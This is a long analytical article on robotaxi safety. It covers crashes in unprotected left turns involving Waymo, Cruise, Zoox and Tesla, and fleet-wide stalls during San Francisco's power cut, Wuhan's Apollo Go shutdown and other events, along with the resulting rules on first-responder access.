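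If the turning car creeps forward 5 meters and moves 1 meter to the left, it can see 104 meters along the lane (10 × 2.6 ÷ 0.25). Human drivers also creep forward to see farther. But this brings the front of the car closer to a lane it can't yet see.

Two Waymo crashes in Los Angeles in 2026 happened near buses. In one, in April, a Waymo was turning left on a green light while a bus waited in the opposite left-turn lane. According to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14621* (2026), a car going straight came out from behind the bus as the Waymo was about to leave the intersection. The Waymo braked and the other car steered left, but their front right sides touched.

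Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13905* (2026) describes the January crash. A Waymo was waiting to turn left onto a larger road, with its front partly in the nearest lane, when a bus stopped in that lane. The Waymo moved across in front of the bus and began to yield again. A car in the next lane then came past the bus and hit the front of the Waymo. Nobody reported an injury in either crash. A driver who stops to let someone through can make a turn look safe when it isn't, because a large stopped vehicle can hide traffic in the next lane.

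### Cruise's wrong prediction in 2022

Even a car in plain view can do something unexpected. On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming vehicle was traveling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The Cruise's software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, directly into the Cruise's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, leaving the Cruise stationary partway through its turn. The other vehicle then left the right-turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise's right rear side. *Incident 1539* (2026), an AI Incident Database entry on a later case, lists the Cruise crash among similar events as a "multiple-injury collision".

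The oncoming vehicle's speed was a clue that it might not turn. At 40 mph, a right turn with a radius of 10 meters requires a sideways acceleration of 32 meters per second squared, about four times what ordinary tires can hold, so the driver would have had to brake hard first. Cruise said in its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (NHTSA, 2022), that the vehicle's position in the right-turn lane "reasonably indicated" a turn, and that the software chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision. That may have been true when the Cruise braked, but by then braking was dangerous if the oncoming vehicle went straight, and continuing was dangerous if it turned. If the Cruise had waited for a longer gap before starting its turn, it would probably have had a safe path in either case.

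Police found the other driver most at fault, but Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove. It released new software on July 6, then gradually brought the turns back. On August 29, it filed a recall covering the 80 systems that had run the old version. Cruise said the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. That shows that the update dealt with this case, but not how the software handles drivers who break the rules in other ways.

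According to the filing, Cruise's cars had made more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns under the earlier software, with one incident of this kind. Companies rarely publish such a figure. The 95% confidence interval for the incident rate runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. The count covers only incidents like this one, so it doesn't give Cruise's total crash rate in left turns.

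### Stopping halfway

A taxi that hesitates partway through a turn can end up in the path of an oncoming car even if it judged the gap correctly. Three seconds into the turn in the first example, the taxi has covered 9 meters and is moving at 6 meters per second. If it then brakes at 3 meters per second squared, it stops two seconds later in the middle of the oncoming lanes, 15 meters from where it started. If it had kept going, it would have been clear by then. It needs another 3.2 seconds to cover the last 10 meters from rest, so the turn takes 8.2 seconds instead of 5.0. An oncoming car that was 6.0 seconds away when the turn began would arrive while the taxi was still in its lane, even though the software had estimated that car's speed correctly.

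The software therefore has to determine when it is too late to abandon the turn. If the oncoming lanes begin 10 meters from the starting point, the car has to start braking within about 2.4 seconds to stop short of them at the same rate. After that, finishing the turn is usually safer than stopping, unless a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk ahead.

On March 7, 2026, passengers filmed a Waymo stopping partway across a road in Phoenix. Inside Edition's *Sisters Terrified After Their Driverless Waymo Nearly Caused Crash* (2026) says they were two sisters on their first driverless ride. The car was trying to cross four lanes of traffic coming from its left and then turn left into another four. Motor1's *Arizona Woman Tries Waymo For The First Time* says it crept into the nearest lane and stopped, forcing several approaching drivers to brake.

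Autoblog's *Waymo Robotaxi Tries to Cross 8 Lanes* (2026) describes the video as showing the car cross two lanes and then stop, even though it seemed to have enough room to reach the median. Drivers coming from the left eventually let it through. It then waited at the median for traffic from the other side and merged without trouble. No vehicles collided. Waymo refunded the fare and told Inside Edition that the event "does not reflect the vast majority" of its service. It has not published an explanation, so the cause could have been a wrong speed estimate, a late change in prediction or something else.

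The second half of that crossing went well because the car could wait in the median. A car that splits the turn in two needs a gap in only one direction at a time. But this works only if the median is deep enough to hold the whole car and the car doesn't stop before it gets there.

### Why wide, fast roads are the worst

On a small street where the car needs 15 meters to clear the oncoming lanes, the turn takes 3.9 seconds. With a one-second margin and traffic at 25 mph, the car needs a clear view of about 54 meters. If it has to travel 35 meters to clear the lanes and traffic is moving at 55 mph, it needs a clear view of 170 meters. At that distance the sensor evidence is much weaker, and the wider road has more lanes in which one vehicle can hide another. Every extra lane also adds traffic, so long gaps are rarer.

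A traffic light helps even without a green arrow, because oncoming drivers eventually get a red and a car already waiting in the intersection can then finish its turn. Where there is no light, the car can turn only when a gap happens to open or someone lets it through.

A mistake on such a road is also likely to be more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 18% of reported crashes involving driverless and test vehicles on roads with limits of 25 mph or less were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police. The share was 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph, and 72% for T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, as tends to happen when a car turns across traffic.

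### No room at the end of the turn

A car can judge the gap correctly and still get stuck if the road it is turning into is blocked, for example by a double-parked van or a line of stopped traffic. If it stops short, its rear may remain in the oncoming lanes. If it steers around the obstacle, it may cross into the lane for traffic coming out of that road.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviors, rates the unprotected left turn as the most demanding for safety. Before a car enters the intersection, the signal must permit the turn, the gap in oncoming traffic must be long enough, and the crosswalk the car will cross must be free of pedestrians. The turn ends when the car is centered in its new lane and clear of the intersection. The conditions for starting don't include room in the new lane, but a car that doesn't check for it can't be sure of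 finishing the turn. Even if the car checks, the space may fill during the five seconds the turn takes.

In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 driving systems because its vehicles sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections and could stop in front of oncoming traffic. The company began its inquiry after a robotaxi made a wide right turn on August 26 and stopped partly in the opposing lane. By December 5, it had found 62 unnecessary crossings, about four a week.

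NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives several causes for the crossings. The software mislabeled double-parked vehicles, the route changed unexpectedly, or the vehicle made a poor attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic and got in other drivers' way. A software update on November 7 fixed only some of the crossings, and Zoox installed a second on December 19.

None of the 62 crossings led to a collision. By the rule of three, the collision rate could still be as high as about one in 20 crossings, if the crossings were independent. The filing doesn't report how many involved left turns or how many ended with a vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic, where the danger was greatest.

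### Tesla's traffic violations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that makes turns on city streets while a human supervises. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. The agency's opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured 23 people in total, and nobody died.

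The most common reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Another 22 reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction.

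NHTSA has no separate category for failing to yield in a left turn, so these reports reveal little about how well FSD judges gaps in oncoming traffic. They show errors in reading signals and choosing lanes, and the crashes happened even though a human was supposed to be watching. NHTSA is examining whether drivers get enough warning to step in. A supervising driver in the left-turn example above would have less than 2.4 seconds from the start of the turn to notice a mistake and stop short of the oncoming lanes.

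The investigation has since grown to at least 80 reports of traffic-law violations, including 62 complaints from owners, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. By March 2026 it was one of three concurrent federal inquiries into FSD, according to Electrek. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a separate petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports of speeding and no crashes.

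### How human drivers compare

Human drivers also make mistakes on this turn, sometimes the same mistake at the same junction. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which left-turn and angle crashes were the largest group of intersection crashes. At one junction in Sumter County, Florida, five drivers between 2020 and 2024 turned left on a flashing yellow arrow and failed to yield to an oncoming vehicle going straight on green.

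In Waymo's human benchmark, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 41% of expected injury crashes and 56% of expected crashes in which an airbag deploys. Left turns across traffic are only part of those totals, and Waymo's published categories don't separate them. Waymo's cars had 12 intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 241 expected. That is a 95% reduction, close to the one for injuries.

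*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the turn because it compares types of crashes. Jang used a language model to sort federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Under a stricter definition of driverless, which left almost only Waymos, it was 0.09 to 0.32 times as large.

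These shares of crashes don't show how often the crashes happen per mile. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes over the same years was 0.32 times the human rate. Multiplying that by Jang's stricter range suggests 90% to 97% fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different groups of human drivers.

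The language model's sorting is a weak point because its accuracy in identifying these turns can't be checked against federal data. As a test, Jang counted every collision with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was making a left turn or U-turn. The driverless share was still smaller than the human share in most comparisons, but it rose to as much as 1.35 times the human share after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble robotaxi driving. Even at that ratio, the driverless rate per mile would be about 57% below the human rate.

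Jang discusses an older study, by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), that seems to conflict with these results. It found that automated vehicles were nearly twice as likely as human drivers to crash when turning. But it combined driverless systems with driver assistance and covered turns of every kind, so it is weaker evidence about today's driverless taxis turning left. Together, the figures make it unlikely that Waymo's cars crash in left turns more often than people do, though they don't rule out poor performance at particular junctions like the one in Phoenix.

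### Who hit whom

In its review of 78 serious Waymo crashes, Understanding AI counted three in which another car turned left into a Waymo's path and four more in which an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. It had no category for crashes in which a Waymo turned left into another vehicle's path.

Two crash narratives from 2026 show that a turning or crossing car can sometimes do little to avoid a collision. In January, a Waymo in Los Angeles was finishing a left turn on a green light when an oncoming car crossed a double yellow line into its lane. The Waymo braked and steered right, but the car hit its front left side and a passenger reported a minor injury, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13656* (2026). Platform Aeronaut also records a May crash in Phoenix, where a pickup in a right-turn lane entered an intersection against a red light, moved left and hit a Waymo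 that was going straight on green.

The wording of Waymo's accounts can obscure its car's part in a crash. In the January bus crash, the company says the passenger car "made contact with" the Waymo, but the Waymo had moved into the road in front of traffic it was supposed to yield to. Jang found that this kind of wording affected the language model's output. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them when given the company's narrative.

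Jang also found that in junction crashes where one vehicle turned into the path of another already on the road, 42% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 5% of human-driven ones. Braking to a stop can make a collision less severe, so this may partly reflect good defensive driving, but it would also be expected if the cars hesitate in the middle of a turn. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how long each car had been stopped and whether it would have avoided the crash if it had kept moving.

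### Teaching software to turn

One system can be too bold in some turns and too timid in others, so making the software uniformly bolder or more cautious won't solve the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. They ran 91 versions of an unprotected left turn three times each, and seven of the 273 runs ended in a collision.

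Yet the researchers rated the system "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five grades, in the first phase of 66% of the runs, and aggressive or assertive in another 18%. Requiring longer gaps might prevent some of the seven collisions, but it would make the system even slower in the runs where it was already timid. Autoware did far worse when another vehicle turned left across its path, colliding in 56% of those runs. Its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers, so the results illustrate the problem but aren't evidence of how well Waymo's cars turn.

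One line of research treats the turn as a game between two drivers. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes an earlier model in which the turning driver can turn or wait, and the oncoming driver can keep going or slow down. The turn works if one goes and the other gives way. If both go, they may crash, and if both give way, each is left waiting for the other. Because real drivers don't always choose the action that is best for them, the paper allows for imperfect rationality.

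A car can judge whether an oncoming driver is likely to yield by moving forward slightly and watching the response. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) builds this into a planner that uses a learned model to predict how the oncoming driver would react to each path the car might take. In 20 simulated left turns across dense traffic, the planner had no collisions and one deadlock. One rival planner tended to get stuck, and another waited longer than necessary.

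Twenty runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of about one in seven turns. Probing, like creeping forward for a better view, is also risky because an oncoming driver can't tell whether the car is testing for a reaction or about to pull out. The Waymo in Phoenix may have looked to other drivers as though it was doing either. A planner that probes needs a firm limit on how far the car will move before the oncoming driver's response is clear, and that limit should be outside the oncoming lane.

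Other researchers train the driving software by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests its system on left turns at a junction without signals and on a version with a pedestrian crossing. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses adversarial training, which exposes the software to deliberately difficult conditions, and tests it on the unprotected left turn as a high-risk case.

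The simulated traffic in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* has a top speed of 15 meters per second, or about 34 mph. Liu and colleagues assumed a limit of 30 mph. Good results at those speeds may not carry over to a road where traffic moves at 55 mph, because the car has to judge vehicles that are much farther away.

### Driving around the turn

A company can also avoid the turn. Cruise did so for about a month in 2022 while it prepared its repair. Autoblog asked why Waymo's navigation had not found a safer route in Phoenix. The usual alternative is to drive straight through the intersection and make three right turns around the next block. With blocks 200 meters long, that adds 800 meters, or half a mile, and takes at least 72 seconds at 25 mph. The detour takes longer than a 19-second wait for a gap, but less time than a wait of several minutes.

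Extra driving also carries risk. At Waymo's average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a half-mile detour would lead to one injury crash per 3 million detours. Waymo doesn't publish how many unprotected left turns its cars make. If they make one every two miles, and all 15 of its intersection injury crashes happened in such turns, there would be about one injury crash per 9 million turns. The detour would then be three times as risky as the turn. It would be riskier as long as the cars made at least one unprotected left turn every six miles.

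A blanket ban on these turns would therefore probably increase injuries in Waymo's fleet, though it could make sense for a newer system with a worse record. The case for avoiding the turn is much stronger at a few wide, fast junctions without signals, where the average risk is a poor guide. There, the car could turn right and then double back at an intersection with a green arrow. The company would have to identify those junctions before something went wrong there, and a road closure could still force a car onto the route it was meant to avoid.

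Cities can remove the need to judge a gap by giving left turns their own signal. The Florida study uses a factor of 0.239 for allowing left turns only on a green arrow, which means about 76% fewer left-turn crashes. That would protect human drivers as well as robotaxis, but the arrow leaves less green time for everyone else. Many places where cars turn left, such as driveways and small side streets, will also never have a signal.

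## Cars that stall and block the road

Some robotaxis have stood in the road for minutes or hours, blocking buses, ambulances and one another, whereas a robotaxi that pauses halfway through a left turn usually moves again within seconds. These long stops rarely end in a crash, so they hardly affect a fleet's crash rate. A single car may stop because its software can't determine what to do. Many cars may stop together because the same event has affected all of them, and the company's staff may then be unable to help them quickly enough.

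### One unsure car

Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to do. But a light might only look dark, for example because of glare. If the software's confidence is too low, the car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. After the worker looks at the scene and answers, the car drives itself across.

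While a car waits for an answer from staff, it stands in its lane and holds up the traffic behind it. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars wait until staff deal with the request, "which usually happens promptly". A 30-second wait delays other drivers only briefly, but a 30-minute wait blocks the street even though nothing on the car has broken.

Engineers have to decide how sure the software must be before it proceeds without asking staff. When staff answer at once, it makes sense for the software to ask often, because asking delays other road users only briefly, while a wrong decision to cross could cause a collision. But the delay grows as more requests wait in the queue. Waymo set its confirmation rules when its fleet was small, and said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it was adjusting them to the fleet's current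 size.

If guidance from remote staff isn't enough, someone has to go to the car and drive or tow it away. US senator Ed Markey (2026) asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, but they refused to tell him.

One stopped car can also hold up others from the same fleet. Sam Gebler, who leads San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first can't determine how to proceed, "the rest turn into paperweights" (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

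San Francisco first had this problem with Cruise's cars in 2022 and 2023. By August 2023, the city had received reports of almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, according to the City & County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Cruise did not disclose how long its cars stayed stopped, so the city had to rely on its own records.

Most of the early reports involved Cruise, but SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told state regulators that monthly reports about Waymo's driverless cars had risen sixfold in 2023. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so these raw counts don't show that each car was stopping more often.

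### When every car asks at once

A company can employ far fewer remote assistants than it has cars because the cars normally need help at different times. But it will have too few assistants if one event causes the whole fleet to need help at once.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 cars each need one minute of help within a ten-minute period, so 100 requests arrive every minute. The company's 20 staff on duty can answer only 20 a minute. The backlog grows by 80 a minute and reaches 800, which takes another 40 minutes to clear even if no more requests arrive. The average car waits 20 minutes. If the same 1,000 requests had arrived evenly over 50 minutes, no car would have had to queue.

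| Hypothetical case | Largest backlog | Time to clear it after requests stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 staff, one minute per request | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Each request takes two minutes | 900 | 90 minutes |

Halving the number of requests shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff does, and is easier in an emergency because a company can send an instruction to every car within minutes but can't find and train another 20 people that quickly. The danger in the last row is realistic because a worker needs longer to understand a jammed intersection than an ordinary one.

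A real queue can behave worse than this one because stopped cars block each other and create traffic jams that cause other cars to request help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from San Francisco's power cut. He pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If ten cars are stuck in a line and staff answer the front car last, none of them can move until that last answer.

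Besides overloaded staff, common-cause failures include network faults, which can cut cars off from remote assistance no matter how many people are on duty. Crowds, closed roads and floods can also trap cars whose software and connections are working.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights began to fail around noon. According to Waymo's filing, its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed, and cars began to sit waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day outside the areas still without power.

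At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once, though SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymos in at least 63 cases.

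The power cut, directly or through the traffic it caused, was probably responsible for most of the stops. Waymo is partly right that its total overstates the effect on traffic, because it includes congestion and routine stops as well as waits at dark signals. But in the summer of 2026, its cars across California made 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles. At that rate, the 829 cars would have made about 400 stops if each had driven 100 miles in the affected area, a quarter of the actual number, though city-center driving probably needs more help than the state average.

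The company also said that its cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that waited a long time for an answer and then crossed safely would presumably count as a success, so the figure is evidence about collisions but only weak evidence about obstruction.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a minute of help, and the requests had been spread evenly over eleven hours, they would have kept only about 11 people busy. So the requests must have been heavily bunched, taken much longer than a minute each, or reached too few people. The same staff presumably also had to help Waymo's cars in other cities.

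Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025), and Waymo's own timeline supports him. Lights had been failing for nearly six hours before the company suspended service. It had started recalling cars to the depot at 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company hadn't canceled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It could have stopped accepting new trips at 5 p.m. and still let existing passengers finish theirs.

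Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give regulators the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker. Without the durations, regulators cannot tell whether the 1,593 stops lasted two minutes each or half an hour.

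After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out to give its cars more context. Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company also gave its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and began ranking problems by urgency.

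Marking the region is the most effective way to reduce the backlog because it prevents the requests. But it works only for dark signals, and only after someone at Waymo has recognized the power cut and marked the right area. Cars caught in a jam for another reason would still send help requests.

### The shutdown in Wuhan

A fault apparently within the operator's own system stopped many Apollo Go cars at once in Wuhan, China. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police began receiving reports of the cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video described by The Express Tribune (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped in fast lanes or on elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic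 delays* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions. Police said nobody was hurt.

Police gave "system failure" as their preliminary explanation. A commentary in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with Apollo Go's cloud servers, so each one carried out its minimal risk maneuver and stopped where it was. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. A lost connection fits the simultaneous stops, but Baidu, which owns Apollo Go, had not published a cause or a list of repairs by September.

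If the explanation is right, the fault lay in the cars' design, which made them stop when they lost their connection. A car that had lost only its connection could have kept driving on the expressway until it reached an exit. More remote staff would not have helped, since the cars couldn't reach them.

A Chinese national standard, in final draft since June 2026, requires a car's onboard system to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would make a fleet less dependent on its network, but the word "reasonable" leaves manufacturers to decide when a car should pull over and when it may stop in its lane.

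Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's had in December. They suspended Apollo Go's Wuhan service and stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses nationwide, which prevented companies from adding cars or entering another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities later resumed issuing permits. In August, Apollo Go's cars returned to parts of Wuhan, mostly outlying districts with simpler roads, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Restarting in these districts limits the harm if the cars shut down again, but it doesn't show that Baidu has fixed the cause.

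### Fireworks and flat batteries

On July 4, 2026, large crowds gathered in San Francisco for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and by the end of the evening others were stopped in traffic lanes. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars brought traffic to a standstill and trapped Muni transit shuttles. Waymo blamed heavy traffic and said several cars had run out of charge. Radio Big Boy's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) also lists unplanned road closures as a cause.

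An electric taxi uses power even when it isn't moving. Suppose its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts. A car with 9 kilowatt-hours left, a tenth of the battery in the Jaguars that Waymo uses, would run out after three hours in a jam. Cars that have worked all day are likely to run low at about the same time, so a long jam can disable several of them within a short period. A dead car can't respond to remote advice, and the cars behind it lose charge while they wait for a tow truck to remove it.

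Witnesses said some Waymos stood still for as long as 20 minutes, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear the cars. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes a resident who told reporters he had sat in traffic for two hours. The crowd would have caused delays even without robotaxis, so the Waymos can't have caused all of that delay.

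Waymo's repairs after the power cut were already in place, but they dealt with traffic signals that had lost power. On July 4, the fleet needed managers to keep cars away from the crowd and recall those with low batteries before the roads filled up. Both decisions depend on treating the fleet as a whole, a point Smith had raised after the power cut. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for major events before they deploy their cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup games.

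### Flooded streets in November

During a storm on November 18, 2026, water spouted from manholes on San Francisco's Oak Street and flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use. Another Waymo was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo had been tracking the storm and had already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. and had not resumed it by 3 p.m.

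Stopping was better for anyone inside than driving into deep water, as a Waymo had done in San Antonio in April. But more cautious software will also stop more often where a human driver would find a way past. To avoid both deep water and blocking the road, the car needs to look for a safe route around the water, and back away or turn off the street if it can't find one.

St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, reports that on November 22 Mayor Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause its San Francisco service from the next day, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides. Pausing early is a dependable remedy if the company can foresee the problem, but power cuts usually come without a forecast. In Atlanta in May, streets also flooded before the National Weather Service had issued its alert, according to The Next Web, and a Waymo became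 stranded despite restrictions based on flood risk.

### Ambulances, fire engines and passengers

During the power cut, at least three Waymos directly hindered San Francisco's emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA describes no contact with a Waymo in any of the three cases, so a crash count would omit them even if a patient had died.

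City dispatchers also lost time trying to reach the company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said that emergency crews had become "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo knew of only two cars that responders had moved by hand, while Carroll's account suggests there were many more. The company may not have known about every case, and neither side has published a full list.

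San Francisco's fire department had already written about 50 reports of such interference in the first seven months of 2023, when the driverless fleets were much smaller. They include cars that drove into firefighters' work areas and cars that stood in the way. In its presentation, the city noted that eye contact, simple gestures and talking on the spot are much faster than calling a company's remote staff. A firefighter can get a human driver to move within seconds by shouting.

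Stalled cars also put other drivers at risk of a crash. During the power cut, some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, and people had to swerve around them in the dark. In Wuhan, similar stops on a fast road led to rear-end collisions.

Traffic can trap passengers in a stalled car even if the doors open. In Wuhan, a car carrying a man who gave his name as Luka stopped on an expressway about 15 minutes into his trip. He needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour, still unable to get out safely, he called the police, who sent someone to drive the car away. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that he waited nearly two hours. Another passenger in the same shutdown got through within seconds of pressing the emergency button and walked away.

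Adding up lost time would capture some of this harm but would badly understate the worst cases. If each of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco delayed ten people by two minutes, the total would be about 530 hours. The patient waiting for the delayed ambulance would account for 40 minutes of that, or about 0.1%.

### NHTSA's warning

In an open letter to developers of driverless cars on July 8, 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

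NHTSA told the companies to concentrate resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It threatened to use its enforcement powers against developers that didn't address significant safety concerns, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the agency specified no penalties. The letter also doesn't name any companies or give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether the pattern is getting worse or which fleet is most responsible.

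NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, that it had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. These could eventually turn the demand into a test that a car must pass. In November, Waymo recalled its software over errors at intersections where a person directs traffic, a related problem, but nothing in the public record ties that recall to the letter.

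Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from the Bay Area, proposed a more specific federal remedy, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, the bill would require companies to provide emergency plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would give public officials a way to keep driverless cars out of a dangerous area. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardize how companies work with first responders. The bill included no money to train first responders, which Mullin acknowledged would be an obstacle.

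### California's two time limits

California had already written similar duties into law. Under state rules due to take effect in July 2026, a company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send it a geofence, an electronic boundary around an area, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave or stay out.

The first limit addresses a real failure, since the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold waited more than 100 times as long as the new rule allows. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called San Francisco's hearing, concluded that Waymo needed more staff and a way to add workers in emergencies. But the limit covers only the time until someone answers, so a company could comply with staff who pick up the phone but can't get the car out of a fire crew's way.

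The second limit has the same gap, because it covers how quickly the company sends the instruction, not how quickly the cars leave. A geofence would probably have worked well at noon on the day of the power cut, when Waymo's cars could still move freely. By 6 p.m., many could not have left. On July 4, a car with a flat battery could not have left either, and in Wuhan the instruction might never have reached the cars if they had really lost their connection. An order to leave can also send dozens of cars onto the same few streets, so officials need to issue it before the area jams.

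Both rules still give emergency officials far more control than they had in December 2025. Outside California, responders depend more on the companies' goodwill. In Austin, a driverless car recently blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and officials said reaching Waymo's remote staff sometimes took longer than that, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*.

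### Are the stoppages mostly a nuisance?

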